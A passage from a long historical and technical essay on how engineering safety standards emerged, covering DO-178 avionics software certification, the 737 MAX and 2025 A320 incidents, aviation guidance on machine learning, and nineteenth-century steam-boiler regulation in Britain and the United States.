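Cost is a less convincing reason. Siemens used B for the signalling of the Canarsie line in New York. Its engineers first saw the method as an extra burden, but concluded that the whole job, from specification to certification, had cost less than conventional development would have. But Siemens was judging its own project, and the savings come near the end, after a company has already paid for training and tools.

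In ClearSy's experience, companies adopt a formal method only if a standard or a customer requires it, or if it makes some task about ten times faster. Line 14 used B because RATP, the customer, insisted on it. Companies adopted automatic checking of line data for its speed, and they have resisted it much less than B itself, since they can add it at the end without changing their development process. By 2020 engineers had written more than 2,500 rules for it, and the French national railway was planning to use it on new interlockings for the next ten years.

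## Certifying avionics software that cannot be tested enough

Railway suppliers can meet the European standards by testing their software, even at the highest safety level. Aircraft manufacturers also test heavily, but regulators want the most dangerous failures to be so rare that no amount of testing could confirm they are that rare.

### How long a test would take

The usual limit for a failure that could bring down an aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows one way to derive this figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures. If each occurs once in a billion hours, the fleet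 can expect about one catastrophic failure in its whole life. Recent types have thousands of aircraft and fly more hours than this, but regulators have kept the figure.

Software doesn't wear out, but its inputs vary unpredictably in flight, so its faults show up at random times and engineers can still speak of a failure rate. Suppose they run a program for t hours and it never fails. If its true failure rate is λ (lambda) per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λt). The engineers can rule out any rate that would have made their clean run less likely than one in a hundred. So they can say with 99 per cent confidence that:

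λ < −ln(0.01) ÷ t ≈ 4.6 ÷ t

Bringing this limit down to one failure in a billion hours would require 4.6 billion hours of testing. Running day and night, 10,000 test rigs would need about 53 years. If the engineers changed the program, they would have to start again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli assume a limit ten times as strict and calculate that, with the same number of rigs, the first failure would take 114 years to appear.

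A bridge engineer can learn more from a short test by adding extra load, because a beam that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 90. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this seldom works for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events. A program that works at 300 knots and at 310 may fail at 307.

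Testers can also track how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend from an experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Real programs do contain faults as rare as some of these. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

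They also express the problem as betting odds. Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours of safe running, that person needs either a billion hours of evidence or a very good reason to have trusted the program beforehand.

### Three programs and a vote

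Designers cope with unreliable hardware by installing several copies of a part, because the copies rarely fail at the same time. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so some designers have asked separate teams to write different programs from one specification. The aircraft then uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

In theory this works very well. Suppose each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, a given pair is wrong together once in a trillion runs. There are three pairs, so at one run per second the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Engineers could confirm the one-in-a-million rate for each program in under two months of testing, then calculate the system's failure rate from those results.

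But the errors are not independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Programmers sometimes make the same mistake, but even when they don't, their programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program gets a tenth of those wrong and all the others right. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But if each program's errors fall randomly among the hard inputs, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is one in 10,000 of all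 inputs, or a hundred times as often.

Engineers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but that would also take more testing than is feasible. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Experiments suggest that separate versions improve reliability, but engineers cannot calculate the improvement by multiplying the versions' individual failure rates.

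### The answer the industry chose

One solution is to depend less on software. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection. Aviation regulators kept the strict limit for the aircraft's systems but stopped trying to measure whether software met it.

Certification relies on a document called DO-178, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Littlewood and Strigini report that methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining in software after checking were considered for DO-178, but none was found reliable enough to use in certification. The document therefore sets no numerical limit on software errors and relies on process assurance, which means drawing confidence from how developers built and checked the product.

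Littlewood and Strigini objected that a good process is also weak evidence for such an extreme claim. If a company has used a method on ten projects and every product has been reliable enough, someone with no other information should put the chance of success on the next project at only 11 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their argument still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to trust the simulator and whatever judged the results. They also thought that DO-178's supporters had drawn the wrong lesson from the fact that such high reliability can't be measured. They argued that if nobody can show that a system is safe enough, society should decide openly whether to accept the risk.

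Refusing to certify such software would also have done harm. Before computers could warn crews that they were approaching the ground, about half of all aviation deaths occurred when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into terrain. Rushby credits a software-based warning system with largely eliminating these accidents.

### How DO-178 works

RTCA, an American standards organisation, published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes DO-178B, published in December 1992, as a complete rewrite. DO-178C, published in December 2011, made smaller changes, and regulators recognised it in 2013. The European organisation EUROCAE publishes the same text under another number. Manufacturers may propose another way of satisfying the regulator, but following DO-178 has been the main route to approval since the 1990s.

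Before developers apply it, safety engineers work out what could happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The worst possible result determines the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: greatly reduces safety margins or overloads the crew | 65 |
| C | Major | 57 |
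| D | Minor | 28 |
| E | No effect on the aircraft's capabilities or the pilots' workload | 0 |

An objective states what developers must achieve and usually leaves the method to them. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 69 at level B. In a preliminary sorting of the level A objectives, Holloway put only 21 in the main argument that the software is correct. One of these is that the finished code must comply with its requirements. Another 36, such as keeping proper records of problems and changes, concern how much confidence that argument deserves. The remaining 14 supply context.

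Developers must also provide traceability, a documented chain from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, software on the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s controlled the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift and help the wheels grip. Opening them in flight could be disastrous. The software opened them, roughly, if both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight or the wheels were spinning fast. Traceability lets a reviewer start from that requirement and find the code that implements it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. If developers add a requirement of their own, they must send it to the safety engineers.

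DO-178 also requires independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. Level A requires this for more objectives than level B. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, relies heavily on approved engineers who work for the companies they oversee. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but adds that these engineers may know a system better than an outsider would.

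### The level A coverage rule

At level A, developers must measure whether their tests exercise every part of every decision in the code. The spoiler rule is a decision with three conditions:

(A and B) or C

A means that the left leg is carrying weight, B that the right leg is, and C that the wheels are spinning fast. These have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Open the spoilers? |
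|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The rule, called modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. The result also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in B, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in C. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations of true and false, but 21 tests can be enough.

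At level B, the tests only have to make the whole decision come out both true and false. Suppose a programmer types "A or B or C" by mistake. Two tests with the wheels still, one with both legs on the ground and one with neither, would satisfy the level B rule and miss the error. Test 2 would catch it, because the faulty program would open the spoilers with one leg in the air.

Rushby points out two less obvious benefits. Developers must derive the tests from the requirements, not the code, so the tests can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. If no such test can reach a piece of code, that code may be there by mistake.

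All four tests can pass even if the requirement is wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. One landing gear leg touched down well before the other, and the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up, so the software kept the spoilers closed for several seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) gives this as an example of software that correctly implemented an unsafe requirement.

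### Replacing tests with proof

Airbus began moving formal methods from research into its software teams in 2001. Under DO-178B, it could replace a required test with a proof only if it persuaded the authorities to accept the alternative. This was awkward because many of the standard's objectives mentioned tests. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, now allows the substitution directly.

Measuring which code the tests have run makes no sense if a proof has replaced the tests. According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, DO-333 therefore requires developers to do four other things:

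- verify every requirement fully, and justify every assumption behind the proofs;
- check that the requirements give an output for every possible input;
- show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on;
- look for code that serves no requirement, by review or another method that isn't formal.

Airbus has used this approach, which it calls unit proof, on parts of the critical software of the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the detailed requirements for each small function as preconditions and postconditions, much as engineers did on the Paris railway project SACEM. Another step produces the function in the programming language C, and a tool tries to prove that it meets the requirements. The proof applies to the C code, so engineers must also check that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, has preserved what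 they proved. They still test the assembled software because its higher-level requirements are written in ordinary language.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, largely because engineers can easily repeat it after a change. This matters because by 2018 checking accounted for about 70 per cent of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software, according to Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues in *Formalise to automate*. They describe a newer process in which engineers write the requirements once, in a formal language, and then choose proof or testing for each function. Airbus hoped to cut the cost of design and unit checking by 75 per cent, but Brahmi and colleagues still considered completely formal development not quite practical for most avionics software.

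### How well the standard works

When Daniels reviewed DO-178B's record in 2014, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no hull loss (an accident that destroys the aircraft) in passenger service had been ascribed to software. He found this comforting but surprising, because he knew of no public data showing why the record was so good, or whether any particular objective in the standard made a difference. He worried that companies trying to save money might drop the one that mattered.

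Jets in service have in effect provided the long test that no laboratory could run. If 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 660 million hours in a decade. By the formula for failure-free runs, a decade without a hull loss caused by software puts the rate of such losses below one in about 140 million hours. But this is an average over many types of aircraft, and it can't show that a new program is safe before it flies.

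Daniels also cites a study by Andy German of software for the C-130J, a military transport. German used static analysis to look for anomalies and found no significant difference between level A and level B software. This is weaker evidence against DO-178B than it may seem, because the standard's two levels differ by only one objective and some extra independence, and many anomalies would never endanger an aircraft. Comparing levels A and D would be much more informative. Daniels proposed having one team check some existing open-source software to level D, while another checked it to level C and then did the extra work for levels B and A.

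Anyone running such a study must first decide what it would mean for a standard to succeed. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports several possibilities from a workshop. A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether software is safe, or it might only prevent certain known mistakes. It might teach developers good habits and keep incompetent companies out. Or it might mainly give certifiers the power to refuse approval, in which case its exact contents would matter less. Several participants thought that the best teams would go on building safe software without any standard. If so, a good safety record could be due more to the teams than to the standard.

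In *Explicate ’78*, written for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to set out the reasoning behind DO-178C. They often found no stated reason why meeting a group of objectives should be enough, and could only assert that it was.

Rushby thinks the aviation industry's habits probably deserve part of the credit. Most of its suppliers have long experience, aircraft manufacturers supervise them closely, and investigators study every accident. A new generation of aircraft arrives only every 10 or 20 years, which leaves time to learn from the last one. He worried that companies were sending software work to places without this safety culture and supervising it less.

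He is also less impressed by the record than Daniels. Several serious incidents had involved software that had flown for far less than a billion hours, so Rushby suggests that recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. He uses this to explain how extra checks for correctness could lower a failure rate at all:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the program has a dangerous flaw × chance that a flawed program fails

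DO-178 mainly reduces the first factor. Manufacturers also extensively test complete systems and aircraft, and Rushby guesses that this testing reduces the second to about one in 1,000. If the product is one in ten million, about one level A program in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw. By these rough numbers, the regulators' one-in-a-billion limit may be stricter than what DO-178 achieves, even if the software rarely causes a crash.

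### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case for DO-178, because its software followed a dangerous requirement. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added the MCAS software to push it back down. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. MCAS could therefore act on a single sensor's reading.

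On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew dealt with several warnings at once, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded airlines how crews should respond but let the 737 MAX keep flying. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the type, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and doesn't activate MCAS if they disagree too much.

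MCAS met its requirements, so neither more testing nor a proof of the code would have prevented the crashes. DO-178 leaves hazard analysis to a separate safety process, as its defenders can reasonably reply, but Holloway points out that DO-178C assumes correct software is safe enough if that process has done its job. A mistake in the safety assessment can leave a dangerous requirement in place and also assign the software to a lower level, where it gets fewer checks.

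The 737 MAX's software met its requirements, but its behaviour brought down two airliners. The crashes spoil the good record of certified software if one counts accidents caused by software behaviour, but not if one counts only code that failed to meet its requirements. The count of accidents matters more for judging whether certification protects passengers.

Rushby had suggested two remedies for flawed requirements years earlier. Engineers could use formal methods to look for hazards in the requirements before anyone writes code. They could also add a monitor, a small separate program that shuts off a function if it violates a basic safety rule. A monitor can be simple enough to check very thoroughly. Losing a function is usually easier for a crew to handle than having it do something dangerous. Boeing's sensor comparison has a similar effect.

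### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself for four or five seconds. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and 4 cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The airline traced the movement to one of the computers that control the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. It probably happened as control switched from one of these computers to another, according to the French investigation agency BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

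Airbus found that the computer was vulnerable when it ran software version L104. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, which could corrupt the computer's data. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, notes that no solar particle storm was under way at the time. It adds that most specialists think a cosmic ray from elsewhere in space was more likely to have flipped bits in the computer's memory.

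Stray radiation is a hardware problem, but the remedy was to replace L104 with another version of the software, which suggests that the other version coped better with corrupted data. Software also handled a fault badly in 2008, when a Qantas A330 dived suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. Investigators found that a design limitation in its flight-control software had contributed.

In 2025 the authorities acted before anyone died. Twenty-nine days after the JetBlue flight, the European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before it next carried passengers. About 6,000 were potentially affected, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. Airbus had identified the worst case as a movement violent enough to overstress the airframe. This danger had remained after certification,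 and the industry found it because it routinely investigates minor accidents.

### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

A neural network that recognises a runway in a camera image does not fit DO-178 well. Developers can write a requirement for the whole network ("find the runway"), but they cannot trace a requirement to any of the numbers it learned in training. The level A coverage rule also helps little, because a network's code mostly multiplies and adds. It contains few decisions, so a handful of tests can satisfy the rule whatever the network has learned.

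In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint group to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA published its first guidance in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The guidance proposed "learning assurance", a form of process assurance that covers data and training as well as code. Developers define the network's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained network on data it was not trained on. The 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, but only if they stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise separated systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and recommended starting with lower-risk applications.

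Testing on unseen data has the same limit as testing ordinary software. If a network gets a million test images right, its developers can be 99 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than 4.6 images in a million. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the network could still misread one about every six hours. Designers can reduce the danger by combining successive images, by adding a conventional monitor of the kind Rushby describes, or by leaving the decision to a pilot. Each measure needs its own evidence, because the network may misread several similar images in a row, and the pilot may have learned to trust the network.

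## What triggered each change and what had to be in place first

Some safety standards follow disasters, as happened after the Armagh collision, but Europe's aviation regulator wrote its guidance on neural networks although no neural network had caused an airliner crash. Anyone who starts from the rules and looks for a disaster behind each one will miss the disasters that led to no rules. Steam boilers are a fairer test of whether disasters create safety standards, because they exploded for more than a century and historians have counted the explosions whether or not a rule followed.

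### Exploding boilers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch. James Watt, whose engines dominated the end of the century, opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. His patent expired in 1800, and other engineers were soon using more than 30 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure gave more power for less money but put much more strain on the boiler. The water in a high-pressure boiler is also hotter than its normal boiling point, so when the shell tears and the pressure drops, much of it turns to steam at once.

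In 1815 a cast-iron boiler blew up in London because one side was too thin. According to Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, the explosion led to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1817. It recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, inspection, a pressure test, and two safety valves, each set to open at a third of the test pressure. Parliament adopted none of these measures. Many owners went on leaving boilers to men who did not understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

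The worst American boiler explosions happened on steamboats. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that the proposal failed because the session was nearly over and members knew almost nothing about boilers. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

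Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which many people believed then exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into a hot, nearly dry boiler, the further the pressure fell, contrary to a popular theory that the water flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Finally, they found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

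Few people who worked with boilers heard about this. Apart from the version in the Institute's journal, there were only 500 copies of the report. The Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in 1849, in an edition of 10,000. Even so, Marten records that in 1866 a jury in Leicester blamed explosive gas for bursting a boiler whose weakness seems to have been its manhole.

### The American laws of 1838 and 1852

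In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed its first safety law that year. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each steamboat's boilers twice a year. The Act gave inspectors no criteria for passing or failing a boiler, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion itself evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because owners seldom had enough money to be worth suing.

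The second law, in 1852, was much more specific. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure, which could never exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without much violence. Every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, so that nobody could weigh it down, and boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality. Inspectors could order changes at any time and could license engineers and pilots. They worked for a new federal agency, the Steamboat Inspection Service, so they no longer lived on fees from the owners.

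Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested both laws against estimates of how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers. Their yearly figures can be grouped like this:

| Years | Explosions | Person-miles travelled | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 0.45 billion | 38 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 7.8 billion | 8.7 |
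| 1853–60 | 47 | 20.8 billion | 2.3 |

Newspapers and Congress saw the number of steamboat explosions quadruple between the late 1820s and about 1850. But travel grew seventeenfold, so the risk to each traveller fell by more than three-quarters before any effective law existed. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 Act made no measurable difference but the 1852 Act did. They estimate that without the 1852 Act, the explosion rate would have kept falling but would have averaged about 2.7 times its actual level over the next eight years.

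The estimate may overstate the Act's effect. By about 1850, builders had replaced the brittle cast iron in boiler ends with wrought iron. Better water gauges arrived around the same time, as did the "doctor pump", which fed water to a boiler while the boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened. When Langlois and colleagues tested other dates for the change, they found no effect for dates before 1852 and a weaker effect for later ones, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also suggest that the government's support for research may have saved more lives than its regulation, but their statistics include no measure of research and so cannot support the comparison.

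Some of the work remained a craft. Under the 1852 Act, the Treasury also introduced the patented Evans safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the guard as a scientific technology that failed and that the practical engineers on the boats resisted.

### Britain's private inspectors

By the early 1850s Parliament had regulated boilers on trains and passenger ships, but not those in factories, where most of the victims were workers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded explosions of boilers on land killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The early records are incomplete, so some of the increase is probably due to better counting. Still, boilers killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, compared with 244 railway passengers killed in accidents.

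William Fairbairn, the engineer who tested iron girders with a water wheel, persuaded 271 Manchester steam users to form an inspection association in 1855. One of its purposes was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association offered advice but no compensation if an inspected boiler burst, so in 1859 a rival company began selling inspection and insurance together. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes it as the first company to do so.

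Boiler insurers had a reason to prevent explosions because they had to pay for them, but the incentive was often weak. Many owners insured their boilers for as little as £100 to get cheap inspections, and with so little at stake, the insurer sometimes did not inspect. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could not shut it down. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and those probably belonged to the more careful owners.

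These companies also helped to keep the state out of boiler inspection. A bill for compulsory inspection failed in 1869, probably because they lobbied against it. In 1871 a parliamentary committee also rejected the idea, under a chairman who sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association. After another run of explosions, Parliament passed an Act in 1882 that allowed the Board of Trade to investigate explosions but required no inspections. The Factory and Workshop Act of 1901 finally made the examination of factory boilers compulsory.

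Deaths began to fall around 1870, even though the number of boilers was rising fast. Bartrip suggests several reasons. Boilermakers were replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel, drilling their rivet holes, and riveting by machine. Private inspection may have helped, as may better-trained workers, better medical care, and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

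### Checking Leveson's figures

Nancy Leveson compared this history with software safety in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905, and attributes the difference to high standards that Britain had finally enforced in the late nineteenth century.

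| Leveson's figure | Check |
|---|---|
| Watt repaired a model steam engine at Glasgow University in 1786 | Wrong. He and his partner were already selling improved engines by about 1780. |
| 233 American steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in 1816–48 | A genuine estimate by the Commissioner of Patents, but probably low. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths at 3,270. |
| More than $3 million of property lost and 2,097 people injured in the same explosions | From the same official estimate, so probably low as well. |
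| 14 deaths in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905 | Plausible but unconfirmed. |

Leveson does not say who counted the deaths in 1905 or which kinds of boiler the totals include, but other records fit the pattern. Britain had 24 deaths in 1884 and 33 in 1885, so 14 in 1905 would continue a long decline. In America, one explosion in March 1905 killed 58 of the 383. Railway Wonders of the World's *A Safety Locomotive Boiler* reports that locomotive boilers exploded very rarely in Britain but fairly often in the United States. America had about twice as many people, so the ratio of 27 to 1 becomes about 14 to 1 per head.

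The gap between Britain and the United States was fairly new. According to Bartrip's table and Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, boilers killed 71 people in Britain and 259 in the United States in 1880, a ratio of less than four to one.

Leveson's explanation is less convincing than her figures. Compulsory examination in British factories was only a few years old in 1905, and most of the fall in deaths came earlier, while Parliament was still refusing to require inspections. The contrast therefore can't show what enforcement achieved. The American steamboat figures are better evidence of its effect because they compare the same rivers before and after a law.

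### From the *Sultana* to the ASME code

The 1852 Act covered steamboats but not American factories, and it did not prevent the worst boiler disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat licensed for 376 passengers, was carrying more than 2,000, most of them soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Workers had recently riveted a thin patch over a bulge in one of its boilers. The explosion and fire probably killed more than 1,500 people. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, notes that the newspapers were full of Abraham Lincoln's assassination and the shooting of his killer, and that the country was tired of mass death. One Philadelphia paper gave the *Sultana* fewer than 200 words.

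A year later, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company became the first American firm to insure boilers. British insurers had already been selling inspection with insurance for seven years, though popular histories link the American company to the *Sultana*. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* demanded compulsory inspection on land, where there were hundreds of boilers for every one afloat. American boilers exploded 170 times in 1880. Only 15 of those explosions were on boats or in dry docks, and 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking mills.

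The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, published a code for testing boilers in 1884, but nobody had to design a boiler to a common standard. On 20 March 1905 an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier.

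*Lap Joint Explosions*, an engineering paper of the period, traces the failure to a lap joint running along the boiler. Because one plate overlaps the next, the shell is not perfectly round. Each rise in pressure pushes it towards a circle and bends the plates slightly at the joint. After many such bends, a crack can grow unseen under the overlap.

Another shoe factory's boiler exploded in nearby Lynn in December 1906. Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908. In 1911, ASME formed a committee to write a code that could apply anywhere, and it issued the code in 1914. The first edition covered basics such as the definition of "maximum allowable working pressure", the minimum distance between rows of rivets, and how much steam a relief valve had to be able to release. Most American states and Canadian provinces later made the code law.

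### Five triggers

The Brockton disaster had far more effect on the rules than the *Sultana*, though it killed far fewer people. Disasters are also only one of five triggers, meaning the events and pressures that made a field adopt a standard or method when it did.

**A disaster followed by an inquiry** led to the advice on safe loads after the Dee Bridge collapse, the standard wind pressure after the Tay Bridge collapse, and the Merrison rules for box girders. The inquiry mattered as much as the disaster, because somebody had to turn the lessons of the accident into a requirement that other designers could use.

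**A statute** usually made slower companies do what the best ones already did. The clearest case is the 1889 railway Act, where two triggers worked together because the Armagh accident prompted the Act. A statute can also work alone, years after Parliament passes it. In 1859, an inspector used a power from 1842 to have Willesden Junction interlocked.

Insurers appear only in the history of boilers. Insurance suited boilers because thousands of owners had similar ones, explosions were frequent enough for insurers to price the risk, and inspectors could find many of the causes. For example, wear or corrosion caused 145 of the 649 explosions in Marten's records whose cause was known.

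The software on line 14 of the Paris metro had a proof because its buyer, RATP, wanted one and could refuse to buy the software without it.

**A new technology without a service record** triggered three of the changes. RATP and its suppliers turned to proofs for SACEM because they had no established way to judge safety software. DO-178 was written as aircraft came to depend on software. The aviation guidance on machine learning had the same trigger.

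Several disasters produced no binding standard. Parliament ignored the 1817 committee's advice, and Congress dropped the ban proposed after the *Aetna*. The *Helen McGregor* disaster led to valuable research, but America had no rule until after the *Moselle*. An explosion in Britain in 1862 killed 29 people and changed nothing. The Royal Commission that followed the Dee collapse opposed legislation on the design of iron bridges, and British railways kept using cast-iron girders.

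Some standards, including the first edition of DO-178, followed no particular disaster. AASHTO's 1994 bridge code was meant to make safety margins more even, and Europe's railway software standard drew on successes with SACEM and line 14.

In some fields, accidents are so frequent that a disaster coming before a standard is almost no evidence that it triggered the standard. When boilers explode every other day, every law about boilers will follow an explosion. An account of the trigger has to explain why one explosion led to a rule after hundreds of others had not.

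| Field | Earlier practice | Trigger | Years from known remedy to compulsion | Codified or proved | Stayed craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British iron bridges | Proof loads and copying | Disaster and inquiry | About 15 (1849 to 1864 or earlier) | Codified: stress limits, then wind pressure | Choosing a form and thinking of the hazards |
| Railway interlocking | Policemen and signalmen's memory | Disaster, then statute | About 30 (1860–1889) | Codified: interlocking on passenger lines | Drawing up the locking table |
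| Paris train-control software | Testing | New technology, then buyer | About 6 for one buyer (1989–1995), never for the industry | Proved: program meets specification | Deciding what to specify |
| Avionics software | Testing and review without a common standard | New technology | No long delay | Codified: objectives for development and checking | Judging how crews will react to a failure |
| American steamboat boilers | Short apprenticeships and trial | Disasters, then statute | 35 (1817–1852) | Codified: yearly test, pressure limit, licences | Repairs and daily running |
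| American land boilers | Makers' own rules | Insurer, then disaster and statute | 56 (1852–1908), in the first strict state | Codified: working pressure, riveting, valves | Finding hidden cracks |
| British land boilers | Makers' own rules | Insurer, then statute | 46 (1855–1901) | Codified: regular examination | Judging whether a worn boiler was still safe |

The dates are approximate because remedies became known gradually and some laws had exceptions. For American land boilers, the count starts with the steamboat law, which had shown by the 1850s that compulsory testing was feasible.

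The longest delays came where thousands of boilers and miles of railway were already in use and each owner would have had to pay to change them. Delays were short where somebody could withhold permission or money before the system went into service, as RATP could and aviation regulators can. Most early requirements protected passengers. Factory workers in both countries waited about half a century longer for protection than steamboat passengers did.

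### Shaw's account of craft, commerce and science

In *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Mary Shaw models how a field acquires the knowledge that goes into a standard. The field begins as a craft, in which talented people solve problems by intuition and learn from failure. When demand grows, commerce adds ways of organising production so that people can make the product repeatedly and at a predictable cost. Commercial production then runs into problems that skill and management cannot solve, and these stimulate science. The field becomes a mature engineering discipline when science, or at least systematically codified knowledge, guides ordinary commercial design.

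Shaw considers a field to have reached this stage when its members make trade-offs with limited time and knowledge, base their decisions on the best codified knowledge, can look that knowledge up, and can predict from a design how the finished thing will behave. Engineering then "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". For example, Pennsylvania's transport department requires designers of simple bridges to use its software, which produces finished drawings from a statement of the problem for bridges of 18 to 200 feet.

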